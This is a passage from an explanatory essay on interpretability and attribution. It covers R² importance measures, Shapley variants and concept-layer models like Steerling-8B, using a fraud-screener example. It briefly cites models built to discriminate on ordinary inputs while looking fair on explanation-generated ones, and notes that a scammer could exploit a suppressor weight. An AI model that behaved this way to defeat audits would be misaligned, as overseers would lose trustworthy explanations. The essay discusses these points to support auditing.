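The researchers chose PatternLocal's settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, by comparing its maps with the known answers on a separate set of images, but an overseer of a real model has no such answers. The overseer would also need training data similar to the case being examined, which a vendor may refuse to share.

### Does importance describe the model or the data?

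The case against weights assumes that an attribution method should mark a variable as important only if that variable is statistically related to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) calls this the statistical association property. The argument for requiring it is that people already assume attribution methods have it. Suppose that a blood marker reveals a disease but has a different normal level in men and women, who get the disease equally often. A good model uses sex to correct the marker. A doctor who sees "sex" high on a list of important variables may conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease, or may know that it doesn't and wrongly dismiss the model.

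One could reply that the model does use the variable. Suppose an innocent invoice sent at the end of the month has s = 0 and d = 2. "Payment request" contributes 2 and "month end" contributes −2, so the score is 0. If we set "month end" to its average, the score rises to 2 and the screener might well stop the message. An explanation that gave "month end" zero importance would leave out the reason this invoice got through.

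Haufe and colleagues answer that "use" is unclear here. Across the company's mail, the score x₁ − x₂ equals s and doesn't vary with the season. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, "month end" is functionally relevant but statistically irrelevant, the reverse of nationality in the earlier example.

The premise seems too strict as a general definition of importance. In PatternLocal's three-variable test, x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the label, because the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. Applied to one variable at a time, the property would rule out giving importance to any of the three variables, although together they determine the label exactly. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that measuring importance one variable at a time is insufficient. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark paper that, in extreme non-linear cases, the information may lie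 only in how features depend on one another.

The premise is much more convincing as a warning about what readers may infer. A contribution correctly shows what the score would be if an activation were average, but it is a poor guide to what is a sign of fraud. Haufe and colleagues accept in the 2026 paper that people need different information for different purposes, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which ones the formula uses. They also make the stronger claim that knowing the formula is never enough for people's usual purposes, such as checking a model for bias or discovering causes. The case of a protected attribute supports this claim.

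### Protected attributes and artefacts with large weights

Suppose two employers' models score job applicants with the same formula, which adds one point to the test result if the applicant is a man. Men and women are equally able on average. The first employer's test underrates men by one point, and the added point corrects for this. The second employer's test is fair, but the model was trained on supervisors' ratings that favoured men by one point.

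| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "man" | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution for a male applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Men's average score minus women's | 0 | 1 |
| The same difference without the term | −1 | 0 |

An auditor can't distinguish the two employers from any list of weights or contributions. Centring doesn't help, because if both employers have the same share of male applicants, their centred contributions are also the same. The third row does distinguish them. For a yes-or-no attribute, it is equivalent to checking the pattern, since the pattern entry is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average score. An auditor who made the first employer delete the term would introduce the bias they wanted to prevent.

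The weight shows that the formula uses sex, which is enough if the rule forbids any use of it. If the rule forbids unequal results, the auditor needs the pattern, which shows whether scores are correlated with sex. But a large pattern entry doesn't prove that the model uses sex as evidence, since the model may be correcting badly for something, as with the weights of 1 and −0.5. To tell which, the auditor has to check whether sex is related to the target in the training data and whether the test gives different results to equally able men and women. The second check needs a measure of ability from outside the model. Supervisors' ratings aren't suitable, because they are the source of the bias at the second employer.

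A reassuring pattern can also go out of date. If the first employer switches to a fair test and keeps the old weights, men gain a point they haven't earned. The pattern from last year's applicants would still show zero, but the auditor could have seen from the weight of 1 that the model adds a point for men whether or not the test is fair.

The same ambiguity arises with artefacts, which are features unrelated to what an image shows, such as a watermark or a scanner's brightness. Suppose a model for reading scans gives a large negative weight to the brightness of an empty corner. The hospital may have scanned its sickest patients on a darker machine, in which case the model has learned a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Or brightness may be unrelated to disease, and the model subtracts it to make scans from different machines comparable. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark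 can get a high importance score purely as a suppressor, without any shortcut learning. A good first check is to compare the corner's brightness in healthy and sick patients, which requires the training images as well as the model.

A harmless suppressor can still be a security problem. If a scammer adds phrases that raise "month end" by one unit and leave "payment request" unchanged, the fraud score falls by one. An overseer who looked only at the pattern would miss this weakness because the entry for "month end" is zero, but could see it from the weight of −1.

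## Dividing credit among correlated variables

The contributions to one email's score, plus the bias, add up to the score. An auditor reviewing a year of mail may want a similar breakdown for the screener in general, with a percentage for each concept, totaling 100%. Statisticians usually look for such percentages by dividing up R², the share of variance explained, which is 1 when the outcome is the screener's own score.

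### The part that two variables share

Let d₁ and d₂ be the dispersion importances of two variables (weight times standard deviation) and ρ their correlation. The variance of their weighted sum is

Var(s) = d₁² + d₂² + 2ρd₁d₂

R² splits in only one way if the variables are uncorrelated, because the last term is zero and each variable has its own term. If they are correlated, the analyst has to choose how to allocate the mixed term between them, since the formula does not determine this.

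Suppose again that "time pressure" and "payment request" have a correlation of 0.8 and "known sender" is unrelated to both. The variance of the score is then 0.79. "Time pressure" by itself accounts for 5% of the variance, "payment request" for 45% and "known sender" for 25%. The remaining 24% is the mixed term, which arises because urgent emails tend to ask for money, so the two concepts raise the score together.

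One way to divide the credit is to add the variables to the model one at a time and credit each with the rise in R² when it enters. But the result depends heavily on the order. "Time pressure" gets 58% if it enters first and 2% if it enters after "payment request". Grömping shows in the 2007 paper that this happens because the first variable gets the whole mixed term and part of the second variable's own term. Darlington's "usefulness" measure credits each variable as if it entered last, and the three concepts then get only 44% in total.

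### Rival ways to divide it

In the simplest case for comparing the proposals, the outcome equals x₁ exactly. The model gives x₂ a weight of zero, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Both variables have a standard deviation of 1.

**The product of coefficient and correlation.** Paul Hoffman proposed this measure in a 1960 paper on clinical judgment, and Pratt's axioms single it out. A variable's share is its standardised coefficient times its correlation with the outcome. Here x₁ gets 1 × 1 = 100% and x₂ gets 0 × 0.8 = 0%. The shares always add up to R² because the method splits every mixed term equally between its two variables. But a share is negative whenever the weight and the correlation have opposite signs. The two urgency concepts have weights of 5 and −3, equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.95, so "time pressure" gets 195% of the variance that the pair produces and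 "urgent wording" gets −95%. Grömping reports that even the method's current advocates treat such cases as abnormal and advise against drawing conclusions until someone has found the cause.

In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging each variable's contribution to R² over all the orders in which the variables can enter the regression. Kruskal made the method better known in 1987. If x₁ enters first, it raises R² from 0 to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ enters first, it raises R² to 0.64 and x₁ adds the other 0.36. The averages are 68% for x₁ and 32% for x₂, so x₂ gets nearly a third of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had implicitly proposed the Shapley value, with R² as the quantity to be divided.

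**Dominance analysis**, which the psychologist David Budescu introduced in 1993, produces the same averages but also compares variables in pairs. The comparisons are based on differences in R², which Azen studied in *Inference for Predictor Comparisons* (2000). One variable "generally dominates" another if its average is higher, and "completely dominates" it if it adds more whichever other variables are already in the model. In the screener, "time pressure" generally dominates "known sender", by 30% to 25%, but does not completely dominate it. "Time pressure" adds 58% by itself but only 2% once "payment request" is in the model, while "known sender" adds 25% in both cases. An auditor learns more from this comparison than from the two averages. Grömping still advises against the full version, because the number of comparisons soon becomes confusing and the underlying analysis is crude.

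Barry Feldman wanted unused variables to get no credit, so in 2005 he proposed averaging over the orderings with unequal weights. With two variables, an ordering's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance still unexplained after the first variable. When x₁ goes first, no variance is left unexplained, so that ordering gets all the weight and x₂, entering last, gets 0%. With more variables, the weight is proportional to the product of one such factor for each step before the last. Feldman's *A Theory of Attribution* derives both the equal-weight and unequal-weight averages from a random order of entry and a few elementary axioms.

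**Relative weights.** With k variables, averaging over orderings requires 2ᵏ − 1 regressions, which is impractical for a model with hundreds of concepts. Jeff Johnson's method from 2000 avoids this by replacing the variables with uncorrelated stand-ins, each as close as possible to its original. In the simple case, the stand-in z₁ explains 80% of the outcome and z₂ explains 20%. The method then divides each stand-in's share among the original variables according to their squared correlations with it. For x₂ these are 0.2 with z₁ and 0.8 with z₂, so it gets 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. The results always match the average over orderings for two variables and are usually close for more.

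The table adds the two correlated concepts in the screener and "month end", the suppressor from the previous section.

| Measure | Unused x₂ | Time pressure | Payment request | Month end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and Pratt | 0% | 17% | 57% | 0% |
| Average over orderings; Johnson | 32% | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Feldman | 0% | 7% | 67% | 33% |

"Known sender" gets 25% under every method, so "time pressure" ranks second in the screener by the plain average and last by the other two. In the last column, Feldman's measure gives the suppressor more credit than any other method does, even though it gives nothing to a variable that the model doesn't use. A rule against crediting unused variables therefore doesn't stop a method from crediting variables that are unrelated to the target.

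Johnson's relative weights can also rank variables differently from dominance analysis. Shabuz and Garthwaite constructed an outcome that is almost entirely a sum of five variables with standardised coefficients of about 0.27 each. A sixth variable has a coefficient of only 0.01 but the highest correlation with the outcome. Dominance analysis ranks the sixth variable first, with a share of 0.170, while relative weights rank it last, with 0.137. The two shares are close, so the rankings alone exaggerate how much the methods disagree. *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* (2026) identifies a more general fault, which is that relative weights make the shares too equal when one underlying factor accounts for most of the variation in the variables.

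### The axioms in conflict

Most of the dispute concerns three requirements:

| Requirement | Hoffman and Pratt | Average over orderings | Johnson | Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares add up to the total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No share is negative | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weight of zero gets a share of zero | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Feldman's measure satisfies all three requirements, and Grömping knew of no other that does. The third requirement conflicts with Shapley's axioms. Shapley's dummy axiom sounds similar but is much weaker, because it requires zero credit only for a variable that adds nothing to any subset of the others. The unused x₂ adds 0.64 to the empty subset, so it isn't a dummy. Reyero Lobo and colleagues make the same point about a popular machine-learning version, in which a feature gets zero only if it is independent of the target and of every other feature.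 The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms, so Feldman's measure must break one of them, and it breaks linearity.

It also costs some stability. An earlier section gave three sets of weights for the urgency concepts that produce nearly the same scores on ordinary mail. These are the shares of "time pressure" and "urgent wording" in the variance that the pair produces:

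| Weights | Hoffman and Pratt | Average over orderings | Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 100%, 0% | 55%, 45% | 100%, 0% |
| 1, 1 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| 5, −3 | 195%, −95% | 64%, 36% | 74%, 26% |

The plain average changes least, because it relies less on the weights that the data do not determine. Grömping found the same tendency in simulations with four variables. Over 500 repetitions of each set-up, Feldman's shares varied distinctly more than the plain average's when the variables were positively correlated, although they varied very little for variables whose true coefficient was zero.

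Grömping's main reason for doubting the zero-weight rule is causal. Suppose x₁ affects the outcome only through x₂ and x₃. In a regression that includes all three, x₁ has a coefficient of zero because the other two already contain its whole effect. Changing x₁ would still change the outcome, and a share of zero would hide this. If instead x₂ drives x₁ and x₁ has no effect on anything, the coefficient of x₁ is again zero, but a share of zero is reasonable. The regression equation can be identical in both cases, so Grömping argues that it is prudent to leave correlated variables some credit when we don't know which case applies. Coleman likewise considers the plain average suitable for explanation and Feldman's measure suitable for prediction.

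This argument is convincing for research on fraud. It is much weaker for an audit of the screener, because we know that the final layer takes the three activations as separate inputs and that none of them acts through another. If a concept's weight is zero, changing its activation does not change the score. An auditor who wants percentages that describe the formula therefore has good reason to insist on the zero-weight rule.

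Grömping recommends the plain average as current best practice, with Feldman's measure as an alternative for people who care more about what a variable adds to the others. But the 2015 review found no convincing theoretical basis for any of the measures, and it predicts that "there will never be an agreed unique allocation of importances" when variables are correlated.

### Fertility in Switzerland, 1888

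The measures often differ less on real data than in these constructed cases. Grömping applied them to data on 182 Swiss provinces in 1888. The outcome is a fertility index, and five variables together explain 50.2% of its variation. "Education" is the percentage of army draftees with more than the minimum schooling, and "examination" is the percentage with the best mark in an army exam. The others are the percentages of men in farming, of Catholics, and of infants who died within a year. The table shows how each measure divides the 50.2% among the five variables.

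| Measure | Education | Examination | Catholic | Farming | Infant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and Pratt | 59.2% | 25.3% | 8.1% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| Average over orderings | 45.9% | 38.7% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Johnson | 47.7% | 36.1% | 9.0% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Feldman | 64.0% | 23.5% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 0.6% |

All four measures rank the variables in the same order, with education first, but they differ on how far ahead it is. Education matters 2.7 times as much as examination by Feldman's measure, but only 1.2 times as much by the plain average. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude from this table that education is the most important variable, but not that it accounts for 64%. Adding the variables in a single fixed order is far worse than any of these methods, since examination gets 72.5% in one order and 2.6% in the reverse order.

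The percentages also don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction. Education and examination both have negative coefficients, so provinces with more schooling had lower fertility, but nobody could tell that from the shares. In the screener, "known sender" gets 25% like every other concept, although it is the only one that lowers the score.

### Two Shapley values for one decision

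Shapley's method can also divide the score of a single case. The prize is then the difference between this score and the average score, and the variables enter one at a time as we learn their values. We need a rule for handling the variables whose values we don't know yet.

One rule, called interventional, ignores the correlation and always fills in unknown variables with their averages. For a weighted sum, learning xⱼ then replaces wⱼmⱼ with wⱼxⱼ, where mⱼ is the average of xⱼ. The score changes by wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ) regardless of the order in which we learn the variables, so the Shapley value is this centred contribution.

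The other rule, called observational, uses the correlation to fill in the values we would expect given what we know. Suppose x₁ = x₂ = 1 in the same simple case, where the score is x₁, the correlation is 0.8 and the averages are zero.

| What we know | Score if we break the correlation | Score if we respect it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

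If we break the correlation, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. If we keep it, x₂ adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.4, and x₁ gets the remaining 0.6.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the correlation. Their reason is that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the properties they represent are related in the outside world, so we can find out what an input does by setting it and leaving the others alone. The paper that introduced SHAP justified it with the observational rule and used the interventional rule as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional rule was the right method and that attempts to improve the approximation made it worse.

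A third option, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), accounts for causes among the variables by considering how the others would change if we set one of them. In the simple case, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises the expected x₁ to 0.8, and the values are again 0.6 and 0.4. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the values are 1 and 0. This is Grömping's argument in another form, and it has the same drawback that somebody has to know the causal structure.

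In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) consider both main rules legitimate and recommend the interventional one for explaining a model and the observational one for learning about the world. To support the first recommendation, they trained a linear model on loans, ranked each applicant's features by both methods and set the top features to their averages one by one. The estimated risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change made by setting that feature to its average.

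In a second, more informative test, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a lasso model. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes, but part of its advantage came from compensating for the lasso's tendency to drop correlated variables. Training an elastic net instead also spread the credit among correlated genes, without changing the attribution method.

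Chen and colleagues also suggest observational values for detecting hidden bias. Body mass index received credit in a model of mortality that didn't include it, because it was correlated with the model's inputs. Nationality could show up in the same way in an explanation of the email screener. But observational values don't distinguish between a variable the model uses and one that is only correlated with its inputs. If x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated and the formula were 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, the values would also be 0.6 and 0.4, so an auditor could not tell whether the formula uses x₂. An auditor can check the weights to see whether the model uses a variable, and separately compare the groups' average scores to see whether they differ.

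### Criticisms and replies

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between the two rules a catch-22. Respecting the correlation makes the result depend on which variables someone chooses to list. If we add x₃, an exact copy of the unused x₂, to the simple case, the values become 0.47 for x₁ and 0.27 for each of the other two. The two unused variables now share more than half the credit, although the model and the decision are the same. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of one model. One lists a sensitive feature alone and the other also lists a harmless feature that perfectly matches it, so the audits would report different numbers.

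Breaking the correlation avoids this but uses inputs that may never occur. A complicated model may behave arbitrarily on such inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminate on ordinary cases but look fair on the artificial ones that the explanation method generates. A vendor cannot do this with a linear final layer, because the layer's weights are the same for every input, but could still do it in the network that computes the concepts.

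Another criticism, from Kumar and colleagues, is that Shapley's linearity axiom relies on adding two games together, which they think means little when a model isn't additive. For example, if a model multiplies several independent variables that average zero, each variable gets an equal share of the result, even if one is far larger than the others. But they grant that the Shapley value fits ordinary intuition when the model is a weighted sum of independent variables. This is a strong defence of centred contributions, although they hardly need game theory to justify them.

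*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some functions and inputs, a feature irrelevant to the prediction gets a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often such cases occur.

Owen and Prieur's *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives the best defence of crediting an unused variable. They calculate that in the simple case the unused variable gets ρ²/2, which rises to one half as the correlation approaches 1. They find equal shares reasonable at that point because, if each variable determines the other exactly, the outcome is as much a function of x₂ as of x₁, and the data give no reason to favour either. They even accept equal shares for 10⁶x₁ + x₂ when x₁ is always a million times x₂. This is a good argument if we know only the inputs and outputs that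 occur in practice, but an auditor who has the weights knows more than that.

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022), which extends Feldman's idea to non-linear models, criticizes Shapley's division because its nearly equal shares can leave a "potentially indecisive importance hierarchy". With weights of 2 and 1, equal standard deviations and a correlation close to 1, Shapley's division gives nearly 50% to each variable, while Feldman's formula gives 80% and 20%. But when the correlation is that high, the data hardly determine the weights, so the 80/20 split may partly reflect chance in the training sample.

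### Theoretical results from 2026

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking agrees with the model it explains, a stable one stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete one orders every pair of features. The proof relies on the fact that, under collinearity, two equally good models can rank a pair of features in opposite orders. A faithful and complete ranking must match each model, so it changes between them and isn't stable. The researchers verified the proof by computer in the language Lean. They also showed that the result applies to observational Shapley values when the features have equal causal effects.

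Their remedy is to average the importance scores of 25 or more separately trained models and report a tie when the data can't separate two features. If half the training runs gave the two urgency concepts weights of 2 and 0, and the other half gave them 0 and 2, both averages would be 1. The tie would accurately summarize what the mail supports, but it would be wrong about every model, since each uses only one of the concepts. An overseer who has to judge the deployed screener can reasonably give up stability and keep the other two properties.

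*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) gives a new reason to doubt the linearity axiom. A common test of an importance ranking is to add the variables in the order it recommends and see how quickly the prize grows. The paper proves that with three or more variables, one can alter a game so that the best order changes but every Shapley value stays the same. This problem does not arise for centred contributions, because each concept adds the same amount whenever it enters, but it can arise for shares of R² among correlated variables.

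*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) extends Feldman's proportional method to data for which nobody has specified a formula in advance, so the method can be used with many more models. The paper describes an input with a coefficient of 0.001 that gets a Shapley share of 0.2028 because of its correlations, but a proportional share of 0.0000005. An auditor still has to decide whether an input that the model barely uses should get credit for its correlations.

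## Concept layers: what an exact sum leaves out

The email screener's score depends on three named concepts and a bias, and so far we have assumed that each activation measures what its name says. A language model must represent far more than any list of named concepts can cover. Its builders can still write every prediction as an exact sum, but some of the terms will have no name, and the named ones may carry information beyond what their names describe. Both problems arise in Steerling-8B, a language model that Madsen and colleagues say uses far more concepts than earlier models of this kind.

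### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B writes by filling in blanks. It starts from a block of 64 masked tokens and reveals them one at a time, choosing at each step the one it can predict most confidently. For each position, the main network produces a hidden state h, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list W of 4,096 output weights. An ordinary language model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get the token's logit, which we can write as h·W. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

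h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, comes from 33,732 concepts that were named before training, such as "academic and commercial publishing". The unknown part, u, comes from another 101,196 concepts that the model forms during training. The residual, ε, is the rest of h.

A small network reads the hidden state and gives each known concept i an activation xᵢ between 0 and 1. The concept also has a fixed vector Kᵢ of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying each vector by its activation and adding up the results gives the known part, and the unknown part works in the same way. Because the step from hidden state to logit is linear, a known concept's contribution to a token's logit is

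xᵢ × (Kᵢ·W)

Here the weight is Kᵢ·W, which is fixed for each pair of concept and token. Suppose the publishing concept has an activation of 0.5, and Kᵢ·W is 4 for "journal" and −1 for "problem". The concept then adds 2 to the logit of "journal" and subtracts 0.5 from the logit of "problem". The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position. The display adds up each concept's contributions over a short passage.

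Other AI models supplied the names and labels. One language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages, and the developers' software grouped the tags into concepts. A smaller model then marked which concepts occur in each of some 11 billion training passages. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The language loss is the error in predicting masked tokens.
- The concept loss is the error in predicting which known concepts a passage contains. The labels don't show where in the passage a concept occurs, so high activation at a single token is enough.
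- The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the unknown part and what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known part and the unknown part.

### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training secures five conditions:

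1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how much an intervention will change the logit.
3. Validity: the interventions put the model in states of a kind that it met in training.
4. Interpretation: the names accurately describe what the variables encode.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

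They call the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. They add that meeting all five would not make the whole network understandable, because the conditions cover only specified questions about the output. They also write that an additive concept layer gives nativeness and exact agreement, which is true of the arithmetic but guarantees less than it seems to.

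### Why the sum is always exact

The residual is h − k − u by definition. Adding k and u back therefore returns h, whatever vectors the concepts have. A hidden state with only two numbers is enough to show this. Suppose h is (4, 2) and a token's output weights are (1, 1), so its logit is 6. We give one known and one unknown concept an activation of 1 each and try two sets of vectors:

| | Known vector | Unknown vector | Residual | Contributions | Logit |
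|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to h | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3, 1 and 2 | 6 |
| Arbitrary | (−2, 5) | (1, 1) | (5, −4) | 3, 2 and 1 | 6 |

Both sums are exact. The arbitrary vectors reconstruct the hidden state badly and leave a much longer residual, but that residual contributes less to this token's logit because its two entries nearly cancel in the sum.

Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix that the three parts, including the residual, sum exactly to the hidden state h. Once training is over, anyone could therefore compute Steerling-8B's logits directly from h and get the same answer without evaluating any concepts. This is impossible in the email screener, because its final layer receives only the concepts, so Steerling-8B's concepts are "native" in a weaker sense than the screener's.

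The same identity complicates deletion. Suppose we set the publishing concept's activation to zero. If the software then recalculates the residual, the residual absorbs the deleted part and no logit changes. Anyone who wants to edit the model therefore has to keep the old residual, and each logit then changes by exactly the concept's contribution. But contributions predict the effect of deletion just as exactly for the arbitrary vectors in the table, where deleting the known concept lowers the logit by 3. Exact agreement is therefore not evidence that training found meaningful concepts.

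### How much of the prediction the concepts cover

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues compare the sizes of the three parts of a token's logit:

coverage = (|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|)

They average this over predictions on text that the model did not see in training. Coverage was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a shorter second stage and 89.3% after the final stage, which taught the model to follow instructions. A reader might take the last figure to mean that named concepts account for nine tenths of each prediction. These three invented predictions have nearly the same coverage:

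| Known part | Unknown part | Residual | Logit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | 0 | +1 | 10 | 90% |
| 0 | +9 | +1 | 10 | 90% |
| +5 | −5 | +1 | 1 | 91% |

Only the first fits that reading. In the third, the known and unknown parts cancel, so the logit equals the residual. But the formula adds absolute values, so it counts both cancelled parts as covered.

No concept named in advance contributed to the second prediction. This matters because the reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to reproduce whatever the known concepts leave over, so the unknown part is itself a kind of residual, split into about a hundred thousand pieces. For instance, knowing that an unnamed concept contributed 9 is of little help in a nationality check.

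Coverage is also measured without comparing competing tokens, so it includes contributions that raise every logit equally and can't affect the choice. If the concepts add 9 to both "yes" and "no", while the residual adds 1 to "yes" and subtracts 1 from "no", coverage is 90% for each token, but only the residual makes "yes" more likely than "no".

Madsen and colleagues took several steps to make this less likely in the real model. The reconstruction loss pushes the residual towards zero. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the residual during training, discourages the model from relying on it. They set the dropout rate at 10% in the main run and raised it to 30% afterwards. In the second stage, they also added a penalty for correlation between the residual and the known concepts.

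Dropout is the best argument against routine cancellation. If the residual usually decided the prediction, switching off parts of it would spoil many predictions and raise the language loss. This pressure against relying on the residual is limited, because the residual is mostly available even at 30% dropout.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a test that gives better evidence than the coverage figure because it measures the effect on the model's output. The company removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues got a less favorable result when they trained smaller models, of about a billion parameters, with no residual from the start. These models scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, compared with 36% for models with a residual. They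 also predicted text worse, so the developers kept the residual.

The two results are compatible, because a model may need the residual while it learns and depend on it much less later. But both tests leave the unknown concepts in place, so neither shows how well the named concepts would work without them. Average benchmark scores can also hide individual decisions that depend on the residual. For a single decision, an overseer would learn more from the signed totals of the three parts, each calculated for the difference in score between the chosen token and the runner-up.

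### Does training on labels only produce the right appearance?

One objection from outside the company is that training on concept labels may only make a model look interpretable. If training pushes activations to match the labels, a later match shows only that the training worked, not that the model uses those concepts to make decisions.

A concept that activated in the right passages but had no influence on the output would have a contribution near zero, so it would not rank high in a list of contributions. The simplest form of the objection therefore fails against such a list. The objection is stronger against the concepts' names, because each concept has two separately learned components, the small network that sets its activation and the vector that acts on the output, and a name could fit one but not the other.

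Guide Labs reports that the activations detect known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The score measures agreement with labels of the kind used in training, so it carries less weight as evidence if the objection is right.

The check on the vectors is more independent. Madsen and colleagues looked up which tokens each concept's vector raises most and had another language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well they matched the concept's name. The average was 3.73 after the main run, in which no loss directly rewarded such a match. It was 3.77 after the second stage, but this score is less convincing because the developers had by then also trained the model to give more probability to a concept's characteristic words when they injected its vector. The earlier score suggests that a typical vector does push the text towards words related to its name, although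 many of the matches could still be poor.

Steering gives further support. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden states in earlier layers and had a language model judge the resulting text, for 72 randomly chosen concepts. Both scores run from 0 to 2:

| Model and method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| After main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
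| After main run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The vectors clearly steer the model's writing toward the concepts they are named for. But after the main run, roughly a third of the concepts never activated at any steering strength, a failure the researchers associate with less frequent concepts. For those, the earlier layers and the detector did not detect the concept from the vector that expresses it in the output. The researchers attribute this to the absence of such injections from the model's training, and they added them in the second stage.

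### When an activation carries more than its name

A concept's name can be incomplete even when its vector is well matched and its detector is accurate. Leakage is information in the concept's activation that the name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" activation that also encodes gender. Its contribution would correctly predict the effect of changing the activation, but a reader would not know that gender was involved.

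The same could happen in the email screener. Suppose the network that estimates "time pressure" gives 0.9 to urgent messages from abroad and 0.8 to equally urgent domestic ones, so the concept adds 0.2 more to the score of a foreign message. Both activations correctly indicate an urgent message, and the contributions still sum to the score, but the screener scores senders differently by nationality. This is worse for the overseer than the earlier case, where foreign senders scored higher because the company had dealt with few of them, but "known sender" did measure whether the sender was known.

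*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a local tissue sample, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. Training can therefore lead the model to store signs of spread in the activation for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then erase that information too, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to grade.

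Training encourages concept activations to carry extra information whenever the named concepts are not enough for the task. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual method requires each activation to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. If every value above 0.5 counts as "present", the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 can carry other information. In the worst case, the paper argues, one component could encode the entire input and still meet the training requirement.

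To measure leakage, they left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then trained one classifier to predict a missing property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's internal values. The reduction in uncertainty, as a share of the total uncertainty about the property, is the information that leaked. They also trained models with a penalty on any part of an activation that its concept can't predict. The table shows the strongest penalty they used:

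| Images | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept model | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, concept model | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
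| Animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts, such as colour and size, reveal little about shape. A concept model still got nearly every image right, but it lost almost all of that ability once the penalty removed the leaked information. The scores in an explanation attributing the answer to colour and size would have added up exactly to the model's output.

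The researchers deliberately chose inadequate concept lists, so the rows show what can happen rather than what is typical. With birds and animals, where the concepts suit the task, the penalty lowered accuracy by about two to four points. It also barely reduced leakage in CIFAR-10, so it doesn't work in every case. Even information that is irrelevant to the answer can leak. The concept model trained on coloured shapes retained 20.6% of the information about orientation, which it didn't need for the task.

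"Never a bottleneck" does not describe every concept model. Parisini and colleagues point out that leakage is impossible if the final layer learns from human labels alone and receives only a yes or no for each concept. Builders often avoid this design because it can reduce accuracy.

### Measuring leakage when accuracy looks perfect

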